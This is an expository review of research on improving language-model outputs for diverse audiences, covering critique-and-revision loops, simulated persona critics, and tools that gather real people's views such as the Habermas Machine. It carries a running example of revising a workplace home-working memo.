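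An answer that names nobody, such as "Yes" to "Can you name a few CEOs?", counts as having no diversity, so it gets an entropy of 0 and a max-gap of 1.

### What the test found

Lahoti and colleagues tested CCSV on Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, using requests about 105 professions. They compared it with simpler prompts, some without examples ("zero-shot") and some with five hand-written examples ("five-shot"). They also adapted the Constitutional AI loop by adding "non-diverse" to the list of faults in its instructions. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are each entropy divided by the share of answers that named people, which removes the automatic zeros.

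| Method | Ethnicity, bits | Gender, bits | Answers naming people | Ethnicity, those answers only | Gender, those answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.02 | 26% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Request plus an instruction to be diverse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 24% | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Request plus "think step by step" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 34% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Five examples | 0.77 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.96 | 0.31 |
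| Five examples with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.27 | 86% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Constitutional AI loop, five examples | 0.38 | 0.23 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| CCSV, no examples | 0.76 | 0.33 | 93% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| CCSV, five examples | 1.08 | 0.49 | 96% | 1.13 | 0.51 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CCSV beats every five-shot method other than their own, but their figures don't fully support this. Plain five-shot prompting is level with it on ethnicity (0.77 to 0.76) and moves ahead (0.96 to 0.82) when only answers that name people are counted. On gender, the adapted Constitutional AI loop overtakes zero-shot CCSV (0.41 to 0.35). A developer willing to write five good examples can therefore get much of the benefit from one generation per request. The paper's text also swaps two results. It reports that zero-shot CCSV gains 72 points on gender and 31 on ethnicity, but the table shows the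 larger gain on ethnicity.

The best evidence for CCSV comes from comparing five-shot CCSV, the last loop in the table, with the Constitutional AI loop two rows above it. Both use the same examples and instructions, and they differ only in that CCSV samples several critiques and revisions and then votes. Among answers that named people, this raised the entropy from 0.68 to 1.13 on ethnicity and from 0.41 to 0.51 on gender. Some of that gain may come from longer lists.

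Nearly three-quarters of the answers to the plain request named nobody, which made it a very weak baseline, but this accounts for only a small part of CCSV's advantage on ethnicity. If the model had named people in 93 per cent of its answers, with no more diversity than before, its score would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.14, well short of CCSV's 0.76. The instruction to be diverse hardly changed the raw scores, but it looks less of a failure when answers that named nobody are left out. Among the few that named people, the entropy on ethnicity was 0.42, compared with 0.15 for the plain request.

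Three human raters also compared each pair of answers, one from the plain request and one from another method, and said which showed the greater diversity of people and cultures and which was more helpful. Their choices gave scores from −1.5 to 1.5, with positive numbers favouring the other method. Zero-shot CCSV scored 0.84 for diversity and 0.89 for helpfulness, and the version with examples scored 0.71 and 0.66. The raters ranked these two versions in the opposite order to entropy. Plain five-shot prompting scored 0.59 on both questions, and the instruction to be diverse scored 0.03 on both.

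Raters judged zero-shot CCSV's answer the more diverse of the two in 89.5 per cent of the ratings, but the competing answer often named nobody, which made it easier to beat. They never compared CCSV's answers with those from five-shot prompting, which would have been a harder test.

### Requests with limits, and questions about culture

A model that adds diversity everywhere could include men when a user asks for female musicians. Lahoti and colleagues tested whether each method kept to the requested gender on such requests while still varying ethnicity. Both versions of CCSV did well at combining the two. The zero-shot prompts mostly kept to the requested gender, but their lists had little ethnic variety. Plain five-shot prompting broke the gender restriction most often, perhaps because the model copied the mix of men and women in its examples.

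The researchers then applied the same prompts, unchanged, to questions about culture, such as "What are your favorite cities?". Their database couldn't score these answers, so the results come only from human raters. Plain five-shot prompting had almost no advantage over the plain request, with a diversity score of 0.08. Its examples were all lists of people, which apparently didn't help the model answer questions about cities or food. Zero-shot CCSV scored 0.47 and the adapted Constitutional AI loop scored 0.36.

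This is the best reason to prefer critiques to examples. A model can follow an instruction to look for a lack of diversity when it revises a list of cities, but an example list of singers gives it little help in writing one. However, the version of CCSV that used examples about people scored highest, at 1.09. This result fits poorly with the researchers' view that prompts without examples carry over better to new tasks. The examples in this version showed the model how to criticise and revise a list, which may be easier to transfer than the lists themselves.

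### Which step does the work

Lahoti and colleagues ran three versions of the loop to separate the effects of pooling and voting. One used a single critique, one pooled several, and one added self-voting to the pooled critiques. Pooling produced most of the improvement in diversity, and voting added a small amount. The differences narrowed when the loop ran a second time, so repeating the loop partly makes up for using a single critique.

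Voting probably adds little because the revisions are so alike. The same model writes them all after reading the same five critiques. That model also does the voting, so it is likely to overlook the same problems it overlooked when revising. An employer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on several critiques than on an elaborate vote.

The test did not compare CCSV with a version that skips the critiques, samples five direct rewrites with an instruction to make the list more diverse, and picks the best. Bai and colleagues found that large models did not need critiques, and in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, choosing among direct rewrites was a strong alternative. The results for CCSV show that five critiques are better than one for this task, but not whether five are better than none with the same amount of computing.

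### Whose goal the critics serve

"Collective" in CCSV's name refers to several samples from one model. Because the critics share their training and their instruction, their mistakes are likely to be related, which limits what a larger panel can add. Sampling several times can still get the model to list more of the problems it can recognise.

Lahoti and colleagues also chose what the critics should look for. They did not ask women, members of ethnic minorities or anyone else whom they would like to see in such a list, or whether they wanted the model to change its answers at all. They say that defining an ideally diverse answer was beyond the scope of their work, but their measures imply one. Entropy on gender is highest when a third of the people are men, a third women and a third in the category "other", and nobody in the study argued for that as a target.

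The 30 human raters did not represent the affected groups either. Sixteen lived in Latin America, ten in Southeast Asia and four in Central Europe, and two-thirds were 30 or younger. They judged whether a list looked diverse, not whether it represented them fairly. The test therefore shows that CCSV changes an answer in the direction its developers intended, and that people outside the affected groups notice the change. It did not test whether the answers match a group's values or whether the group would accept them.

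An employer could replace the instruction about diversity with "identify anything that a parent, a manager or a receptionist could not accept". The same software would then produce five critiques of the home-working memo, pool them and vote on the revisions. The CCSV results do not show that real parents would prefer the revised memo.

Nobody appears to have published a test of CCSV on newer models. The nearest evidence is in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025). Wang, Pan and colleagues put the same 105 questions about people to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. They asked for exactly ten names per answer, which removes the problem of list length, and combined three answers per question. Their score is the average entropy for nationality, ethnicity and region, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

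Adding a request to be as diverse as possible raised GPT-4o's score from 0.315 to 0.370 and the larger Llama model's from 0.311 to 0.341, but the smaller Llama model did not improve. Showing GPT-4o its previous answers and asking for different ones gave a score of 0.378, hardly better than the simple request. Asking the question in English, Chinese and Japanese and merging the results gave GPT-4o its highest score, 0.415. Newer models therefore improve only modestly with a plain instruction, and any new test of CCSV should use that instruction as its baseline.

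Wang and colleagues also checked whether the people the model named exist, which CCSV's raters were not asked to do. When the model was told in English that it was a Chinese-speaking assistant, human checkers could match only 77 of a sample of 105 Chinese names to a person in the right profession. When the question was in Chinese, they could match 92. An invented person raises a diversity score as much as a real one, so critiques that ask for more variety need to be combined with fact-checking.

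### How much of the change comes from the critique

A revised answer differs from its draft partly because the critique was useful and partly because models rarely produce the same text twice. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* by running the same process repeatedly. Their system proposes biological explanations for unexpected experimental results. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests a chain of causes, another criticises it, and the first responds and revises.

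The researchers used four unpublished cases and kept the opening explanations for each case fixed. They then ran the rest of the process five times with no critique, five times with one round and five times with up to five rounds. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared matching explanations from different runs and decided whether they described the same mechanism. Byun and colleagues define the extra effect of critique as

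extra divergence = D(between settings) − D(within settings)

D is the share of matching pairs that describe different mechanisms. Extra divergence is D between runs with different numbers of critique rounds, minus the average D between reruns with the same number. Going from no critique to one round gave an extra divergence of 34.5 percentage points. Going from one round to five gave 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Results were similar with two other models as judges.

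Most of the change therefore came with the first round, which fits what Bai and colleagues noticed when they read their revisions. But the change was also unstable. Without critique, the reruns always ended with the same mechanisms. With one round, two runs that had started from identical explanations ended with different mechanisms in 67 per cent of pairs on average, and in 58 to 76 per cent depending on the case. The difference between runs with and without critique was about 68 per cent, which is the 33.5 per cent average across the two settings plus the extra 34.5 points.

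Two criticised versions were about as different from each other as either was from the uncriticised one. If critique reliably steered the system toward one better explanation, the criticised versions should have resembled each other more. Several good explanations may exist, so this pattern doesn't prove that the critiques were bad, but it does mean that a single run of a critique loop doesn't reliably show what the critics' objections require. An employer who runs the loop on the memo three times can see which changes recur and which were due to random sampling.

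The model that proposed the explanations also conceded 61 per cent of the 332 separate demands in the critiques. It gave reasons against 27 per cent, partly addressed 9 per cent and ignored 3 per cent. Byun and colleagues had no experimental results to show which side was right, so they could measure how much the explanations changed but not whether they improved.

Their measure of change also depends on the judge's instructions. When the researchers deliberately replaced the first cause in an explanation, the judge detected a different mechanism in 83 per cent of cases with the main study's instructions. It did so in 38 per cent of cases when the instructions did not define "the same mechanism", and in 96 per cent when they required it to compare the explanations step by step.

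### What a revision damages

A reviser can satisfy a critic and still make the document worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* on five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question came with an expert-written checklist of what a good report should cover. After the first draft, a simulated user pointed out one missing item, asked for a change of format, or told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it. A model scored the reports against the checklist. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of its judgements and agreed with about 96 per cent.

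The agents made the requested change around 90 per cent of the time. But when the user asked for missing content, 31 per cent of the checklist items that the first draft had fully or partly covered scored lower in the second. After requests about format, which should not have affected the content, 21 per cent scored lower. The general instruction to reflect led to the fewest lower scores, about 13 per cent on average. After the user told them what content to add, four of the five agents covered less of the checklist than before.

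For the three main agents other than DR Tulu that provide citations, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell under every kind of feedback. In the most extreme case, 68 per cent of the reports that Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research returned after the instruction to reflect had no citations.

Unlike Byun and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not compare these losses with those from an ordinary rerun. Some of the damage may therefore come from the variation in any complete rewrite and have little to do with the feedback. Either way, the report's reader loses correct paragraphs that nobody asked to remove.

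Repeated feedback can also undo earlier repairs. By the fourth version, Sonar Deep Research still satisfied only 66 per cent of all the requests it had received, compared with 90 per cent after the first. When the agents received several requests in one round, they covered more of the checklist and damaged less of what was already there. This supports CCSV's practice of pooling critiques before rewriting. For the memo, it suggests collecting the objections of the manager, the receptionist and the parent first, instead of revising for each in turn.

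Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. One turned the feedback into a detailed editing plan, and the other handed the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. With OpenAI's agent, the share of damaged items after content feedback fell from 29.6 per cent to 16.1 per cent with the plan and 10.7 per cent with the separate model. But the agent's citation accuracy dropped further with either remedy than without one.

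Most of these agents run on small or older models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and current systems may do less damage when they revise. The researchers tested a stronger model, o3, on only ten questions, where it damaged 19 per cent of the covered items after content feedback. A one-page memo is also easier to revise without losses than a report of several thousand words. But the simulated users made clear requests that did not conflict, and Chen and colleagues expect contradictory feedback to be harder to handle. The memo's reviser would face contradictory feedback if the manager insisted that the whole team be present until half past five.

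## Can simulated members of a group serve as its critics?

CCSV takes five critiques from one model without asking it to represent anyone. A simulated focus group gives each critic a persona prompt, so a simulated liberal parent in Ohio and a simulated retired engineer in Texas might both object to a draft. This costs far less than recruiting real people. Researchers have mostly tested either whether real members of the group prefer the resulting text or whether the simulated members raise the same points as real ones.

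### How Plurals builds a focus group

Plurals, a software library by Ashkinaze and colleagues, builds personas from survey respondents. Given a description such as "liberal" or "Californian under 40", it picks a matching person at random from the 2024 pilot of the American National Election Studies. Pollsters weight respondents to correct for groups that the survey reached too rarely or too often, and Plurals uses these weights, so a respondent with a weight of 2 is twice as likely to be picked as one with a weight of 1. A separate template contains the instructions for playing the persona. While developing the library, Ashkinaze and colleagues noticed that models kept to their personas better when told not to be "overly polite".

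These detailed personas produced more varied answers than the bare prompt "You are a liberal" in every comparison using Claude Sonnet and in 95 per cent of those using GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this almost true by definition, since different prompts should give different answers. The result doesn't show whether the answers vary in the way real liberals' answers do.

The user controls which replies each critic sees by choosing an ensemble, a chain, a graph or a debate between two personas. The user can also limit how many earlier replies each critic reads, or shuffle the order of a chain in every round.

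Combination instructions tell a critic what to do with the replies it sees. Some of the ready-made ones come from theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that citizens should reason together before they decide. Earlier theorists stressed rational argument and consensus, while later ones also valued stories and personal testimony and accepted that disagreement may remain. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models debate 30 ballot measures, instructing them to favour either rational or emotional arguments. Twenty people who tried to tell the two kinds of debate apart were right 89 per cent of the time, so the instructions do change how the models argue.

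The moderator that merges the replies can work from the user's instructions or write its own for the task.

### Three tests with real audiences

One experiment concerned charter schools, which in the United States receive public money but operate outside the usual school system. Liberals tend to be less keen on them than conservatives are. The task was to describe a charter school that liberal parents would send a child to. Claude Sonnet was prompted to reason step by step and wrote a draft. Three simulated liberal parents each criticised the draft without seeing the others' comments. A model with no persona then answered a variant of the original prompt, taking the three critiques into account.

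The researchers made 15 such descriptions and paired each with one the model had written in a single attempt from the step-by-step prompt. They recruited 20 liberal parents through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The parents saw the pairs in random order, without knowing which text was which, and picked the school they would choose for a child. They picked the school in the revised description 69 per cent of the time.

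Two other experiments followed a similar plan, one about a company selling solar panels to conservatives and one about a homeless shelter in the reader's neighbourhood.

| Text | Simulated group | Real judges | Chose the simulated group's version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar company | 10 conservatives, asked what they would want | 20 conservatives, 15 choices each | 88% | 84–91% |
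| Charter school | 3 liberal parents, criticising a draft | 20 liberal parents, 15 choices each | 69% | 63–74% |
| Homeless shelter | 3 liberals, criticising a draft | 20 liberals, 10 choices each | 66% | 60–73% |

The highest figure comes from the solar experiment, which did not test critique because there was no draft to criticise. Ten simulated conservatives listed the features they would like, and a moderator wrote a 50-word pitch from their answers. The competing text was also easier to beat, because it came from a plain request without step-by-step reasoning. Only the school and shelter experiments used critique and revision, and in those the real audience still preferred the uncriticised text about one time in three.

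The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 300 choices by 20 people as if 300 people had made one each. Suppose any one parent's choices have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. The 300 choices then carry as much information as 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 125 independent ones, and the interval for the school widens to about 61 to 77 per cent. The preference would still hold after that correction, but 20 people from one recruitment service are a small, narrow sample of America's liberal parents.

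### Did the personas matter?

The revised school descriptions took five model calls (a draft, three critiques and a rewrite), while the descriptions they were compared with took one. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not include a five-call version without personas, so the parents may have preferred the revised text only because it had been through a second round of work. Two more versions would help settle this, one using three critics without personas and the other using three simulated conservatives, with the result shown to liberal parents. If liberal parents liked the second version just as much, matching the personas to the audience would have made no difference.

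The solar experiment has a similar gap. In pilot runs, a model told to appeal to conservatives wrote ideological pitches that stressed, for example, that a veteran had founded the company. The simulated conservatives mostly named practical features, and the researchers expected them to bring up things like rural weather. This is a sensible explanation for the 88 per cent, but the two versions also began from different questions. Asking a model what a customer would want from a solar company may produce practical answers with or without a persona.

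Even proof that personas help would not show that they would work for the home-working memo, because each real audience came from one political side and chose the more compelling of two texts. Nobody asked conservatives about the charter school or checked whether the liberals found either description acceptable. A memo revised by three simulated parents might please real parents by giving them the early finish that the manager can't accept.

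### Portraits by outsiders

A persona can persuade an audience without resembling its members, just as a copywriter can. The resemblance matters more if an employer wants to use the persona to learn what parents would object to.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) gave two reasons to doubt that simulated members of a group can serve as its critics. First, online text rarely states its author's identity, and a phrase such as "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who can see. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore imitate what others imagine about blind people. Second, training rewards a model for producing the most likely words, which favours a group's most typical answer over its range of answers.

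Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans to test this across 16 identities. Some people answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures to compare four models' answers with both sets. When the models were asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On political questions, the problem persisted for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, but not for white people. When asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, one model mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

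The models' answers were also less varied than people's in nearly every comparison. When the researchers sorted 100 answers into five categories, the GPT models' answers typically fell into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. Real respondents pointed out that pronouns vary, and one used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced gibberish, without making its opinions as varied as people's.

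The newest model in that study is the GPT-4 of June 2023, so its specific answers are out of date. Evidence for the proposed remedies is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a name typical of Black Americans often brought answers closer to those of real Black respondents than the group label did, but Lutz and colleagues later found that surnames did not improve the fit with survey answers. The finding that simulated answers span a narrow range has held up better, since the same pattern appeared in later survey tests of persona prompts.

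Wang and colleagues asked models for ideas, such as the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and measured how wide a range of answers each kind of persona produced. All four models could reach their widest range without demographic labels. In three of them, the widest range came from random biographies, which might mention a cat and a favourite meal. An employer who only wants a longer list of possible objections could use personas like these and avoid attributing invented objections to real groups.

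### Points that real commenters made

The best test so far of whether simulated stakeholders raise real objections uses public comments on proposed US regulations. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and built a benchmark from 558 proposals and 43,371 separate claims that commenters had made about them. A model reads a proposal and suggests changes, and another model then checks which of the first model's claims match a commenter's.

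Spangher and colleagues report precision, the share of the model's claims that some real commenter also made, and recall, the share of the real commenters' claims that the model also made. They ran each model once with no persona, then seven times as different stakeholders, such as a labour union, a law firm or an affected individual, and pooled the results.

| Model | Precision, no persona | Precision, seven personas | Recall, no persona | Recall, seven personas |
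|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Running seven personas found many more of the real claims than a single run did. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of this gain to volume, since the persona runs produced three to six times as many claims for every model except Llama-3.3-70B. Precision, the share of claims that matched real ones, hardly changed. It should have risen if the personas had given the models information about what each group cares about. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the success of Plurals came from extra attempts.

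A claim that nobody made can still be a good one, and two real commenters won't raise all the same points either, so the target for precision is below 100 per cent. The kinds of claim that the models left out are more telling. GPT-5-mini wanted to modify the proposal in 86 per cent of its claims and opposed it in 5 per cent, compared with 44 and 30 per cent for people. Sixty per cent of the model's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's. Arguments from experience made up 0.8 per cent of the model's claims and 5.8 per cent of people's. People concentrated on a few provisions that mattered to them, while the models commented on nearly everything.

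These tendencies make simulated members worse critics. An employer who shows the memo to simulated staff would get many polite amendments but might never learn that a third of the real staff reject the whole idea.

Where a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed with labour unions least often and with government bodies or industry most often. Safety made up three-quarters of the unions' claims in this comparison and 6 per cent of the models'. A model told to write as a union changed its stance but kept its procedural and economic arguments. The models matched the manner of real comments far better than their content, with 65 to 82 per cent of their argument types and stylistic habits matching those of real commenters. A reader could easily mistake this resemblance for knowledge of the group.

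Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its precision to 24.7 per cent, more than the personas did. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information more than instruction. But the added facts also cut recall from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent, so the model gained precision partly by missing more of the points it was meant to find.

The researchers suspect that the legal language of the proposals makes the models write more like lawyers. They did not test this, but if they are right, personas may work better on a plainly written office memo. The real comments may also not represent the groups they came from, because the commenters chose to take part and a union's official submission is not a survey of its members. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, ran with a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better.

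### One forecaster or many actors?

A simulated focus group assumes that separate critics notice more than a single model would. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, by Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), tests that assumption with PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 policies on artificial intelligence. Models received only evidence dated before each decision and had to predict which of 34 kinds of stakeholder the policy would affect and whether each would benefit or suffer.

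The scores combine precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.3. Le and colleagues scored the direction of the effect by calculating F1 separately for benefits and harms and averaging the two. Always guessing the more common answer gives an average of 0.39.

One version asked a single model about all the stakeholders in one prompt. Another had a separate agent role-play each stakeholder. On 153 policies, the single prompt scored higher than the separate agents with all three models tested, by 0.07 to 0.12 on the direction of the effect and by 0.05 to 0.14 on who would be affected. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise once changed the scores by 0.02 at most. Le and colleagues think putting all the stakeholders in one prompt helps because the model can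 compare them.

Longer conversations did not help either. Twenty rounds of private messages between agents lowered one model's score on 20 policies from 0.73 to 0.64. In debates, the score stayed about the same, mainly because the agents almost never changed their answers.

In another experiment, Le and colleagues tested why agents take up one another's ideas by restarting them from the point at which they had accepted a partner's proposal. The agents took the suggested action in 5.8 per cent of 121 cases without the proposal, 35.5 per cent with the partner's full pitch, and 40.5 per cent when the action was listed as an option with no argument for it. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. So if the simulated receptionist proposes a phone rota and the simulated parent then supports it, the parent may only be repeating an option that has appeared in the prompt.

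Past examples helped more than stakeholder profiles. Giving models sixteen past examples with their correct answers improved predictions of benefit and harm in eight of nine combinations of model and method. Adding a detailed profile of each stakeholder's activities and interests lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45.

PolicyCast is weaker evidence about critics than the American comments are. Predicting that chipmakers will lose from a policy is easier than predicting what they would object to in a particular paragraph. The correct answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.5's reading of published expert analyses, so they record what experts thought would happen to stakeholders, not what the stakeholders said. The three models (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) are also old. Still, the result suggests that the employer could first try a simpler alternative, a single prompt that asks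 how the memo would affect managers, receptionists and parents, with last year's complaints attached.

### Critics tied to real people

Some designs simulate real people instead of invented ones. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching tool built on voice interviews that an AI interviewer held with 90 American residents about the minimum wage and about hiring at home or abroad. When a user writes a policy, GPT-4.1 reads each transcript, predicts that person's support on a scale from 0 to 100, and picks out passages that explain the prediction. The user can then listen to 60 to 90 seconds of the person's own voice. If the user changes the policy, the software repeats the process and the interviewees' pictures move along the scale.

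The model's predictions matched interviewees' earlier survey answers 82 per cent of the time. That figure covers the two original proposals, which were also the subjects of the interviews. Ravi and colleagues did not ask the interviewees about the users' revised policies, although the tool's main purpose is to predict reactions to revisions. The audio may make a wrong prediction more convincing, because the model chooses clips that support whatever stance it has predicted. A clip of someone talking about wages in general also does not show that they would object to a particular draft.

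In an experiment, 44 students tried to write policies with the widest support. Some had the full tool, which let them hear the interviewees, while others saw only how predicted support was spread across anonymous icons. Both groups reached about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support. But the students with the full tool acknowledged opposing views more often in their policies, with an average score of 0.59 out of 1 compared with 0.31, and said they understood others better. One student without the voices described making a policy "as neutral as possible by adding more and more words". Simulated readers can therefore give vague policies high scores.

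In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) present Habermolt, a public website where a language model acts as each user's agent under standing instructions. The agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and submits an opinion on the user's behalf. It can also propose a group statement and rank those of others. The user may not learn of this until later, but can edit the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time.

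Low and colleagues tested whether the agents reflect their users by measuring how similar the opinions in each discussion were. Software converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 meaning the closest match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed a fresh interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

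This seems to reflect the model's own view, but the evidence is only suggestive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views than those who don't. A distinctive opinion may also misrepresent what the user thinks. Asking users whether they recognise themselves in the opinions would test this directly.

Users could in principle supply that test by correcting their agents. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future opinions, so the user has to edit each earlier one separately. Low and colleagues compared how well different methods produced a statement that participants would recognise as their own, but two language models judged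 this from the agents' profiles and opinions. One judge preferred the site's statements to those from a single model call 62 per cent of the time and the other 93 per cent, a gap wide enough that users' own judgements are still needed.

### Choosing whom to simulate

If a company has survey answers from 500 employees, it can't easily read critiques from 500 simulated ones. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, select a small panel that covers the whole population. Each agent is a model whose prompt contains a few real people's answers and no demographic labels. The method minimises the average distance between each person and the most similar agent:

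gap = (1 / number of people) × sum over people of (distance to the nearest agent)

Suppose five employees want 0, 0, 2, 2 and 5 office days a week, and each possible agent copies one of them exactly. The best single agent wants 2 days, which leaves a gap of (2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 3) / 5 = 1.4. Adding an agent who wants 0 days reduces the gap to 0.6, while adding one who wants 5 reduces it only to 0.8. The method therefore adds the agent who wants 0, and the employee who wants 5 gets no critic until the panel has three members.

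Picking the most useful agent at each step is much faster than trying every possible panel. With a fixed pool of candidates, this method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible improvement, though the guarantee weakens when agents imitate their people badly. Nguyen and colleagues report that their panels represented school pupils and survey respondents better than the alternatives did, and behaved like those people on new tasks. A third test population was itself simulated, so it can't show that the panels resemble real people. The tasks were mainly multiple-choice questions and image descriptions, and no task involved criticising a draft.

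The example also shows that the formula's use of an average is a choice. Averaging favours large clusters of opinion, whereas an employer looking for objections may care most about the one person everyone else has overlooked.

Simulated critics may be most useful when real people correct them. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes more than a year of work with a university's emergency team on a simulation of a graduation ceremony, which grew to 13,000 agents. Early, imperfect versions prompted staff to explain roles and relationships that nobody had written down, and the work later shaped volunteer training and evacuation procedures. The team did not use the simulation to forecast an evacuation. The employer could similarly show the simulated parent's objections to three actual parents and ask what is wrong or missing, which would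 probably bring up details such as when the nursery closes.

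## What changes when people write the critiques or the rules themselves?

Real people know things that simulated critics don't, and they are the ones who have to accept the memo. Researchers have asked people to criticise drafts and to write rules for a model to follow. The evidence is better for critiques, because people who criticise a draft can read the revision and say whether they prefer it, while people who write rules seldom get to judge the resulting model.

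### A discussion run by the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine takes its name from the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. It acts as a caucus mediator, which means that it deals with each person in private and then proposes a text meant to suit them all. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a typical session, five people spent about an hour on three questions of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through five steps:

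1. Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The machine wrote several group statements from these opinions, and the participants rated and ranked them.
3. A ranked-choice count, the Schulze method, picked a winner. Each participant then wrote a private critique of it.
4. The machine wrote revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rated and ranked these as well.
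5. The participants chose between the first winner and the winning revision.

The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They never spoke to one another, so they learned what the others thought only through the statements.

An employer could run the same steps with five employees. The parent would mention the nursery in their opinion, or in their critique if the first memo ignored it.

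### Predicting each person's vote

Before participants see a statement, the software selects it through a simulated election. One model writes 16 candidates. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each participant would rank them, based on that person's opinion and, in the second round, their critique as well. The software combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats this process to produce each of the statements that the participants then rank themselves.

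Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version to write statements, training it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. This training data came from 2,473 people who had discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups.

The reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The reward model gives each statement a score r for a particular person, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices under this formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

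P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that, for the parent, the model gives a score of 1.5 to a memo with core hours and 0.5 to a memo with a fixed finish at half past five. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the parent prefers the memo with core hours is about 73 per cent.

The researchers also tested versions of the Habermas Machine with parts removed (ablation). According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. Voting added little in CCSV, but its voting model had no information about any particular reader. The Habermas Machine's reward model was trained on thousands of real rankings and predicts each participant's vote from that person's own words.

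That training is hard to replace with a prompt. Tessler and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model, to predict the rankings without fine-tuning, and it did worse than the small reward model. Elle had similar trouble getting reward models to score answers as a described group would. An employer could copy the machine's steps with an ordinary chatbot, but the simulated election would probably work less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a current model might narrow the gap.

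### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and could earn a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

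The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A further 155 people from outside the groups rated them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine, which is a broader claim than this result. The outside raters did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

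A lead of 12 points over members of the public with a few instructions doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The experiment also left out the critique round, so it compares only first drafts. A professional who could read the participants' objections and revise the draft would be much harder to beat. But the machine takes seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, so it could be useful even if it only matched them.

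### What the written critiques added

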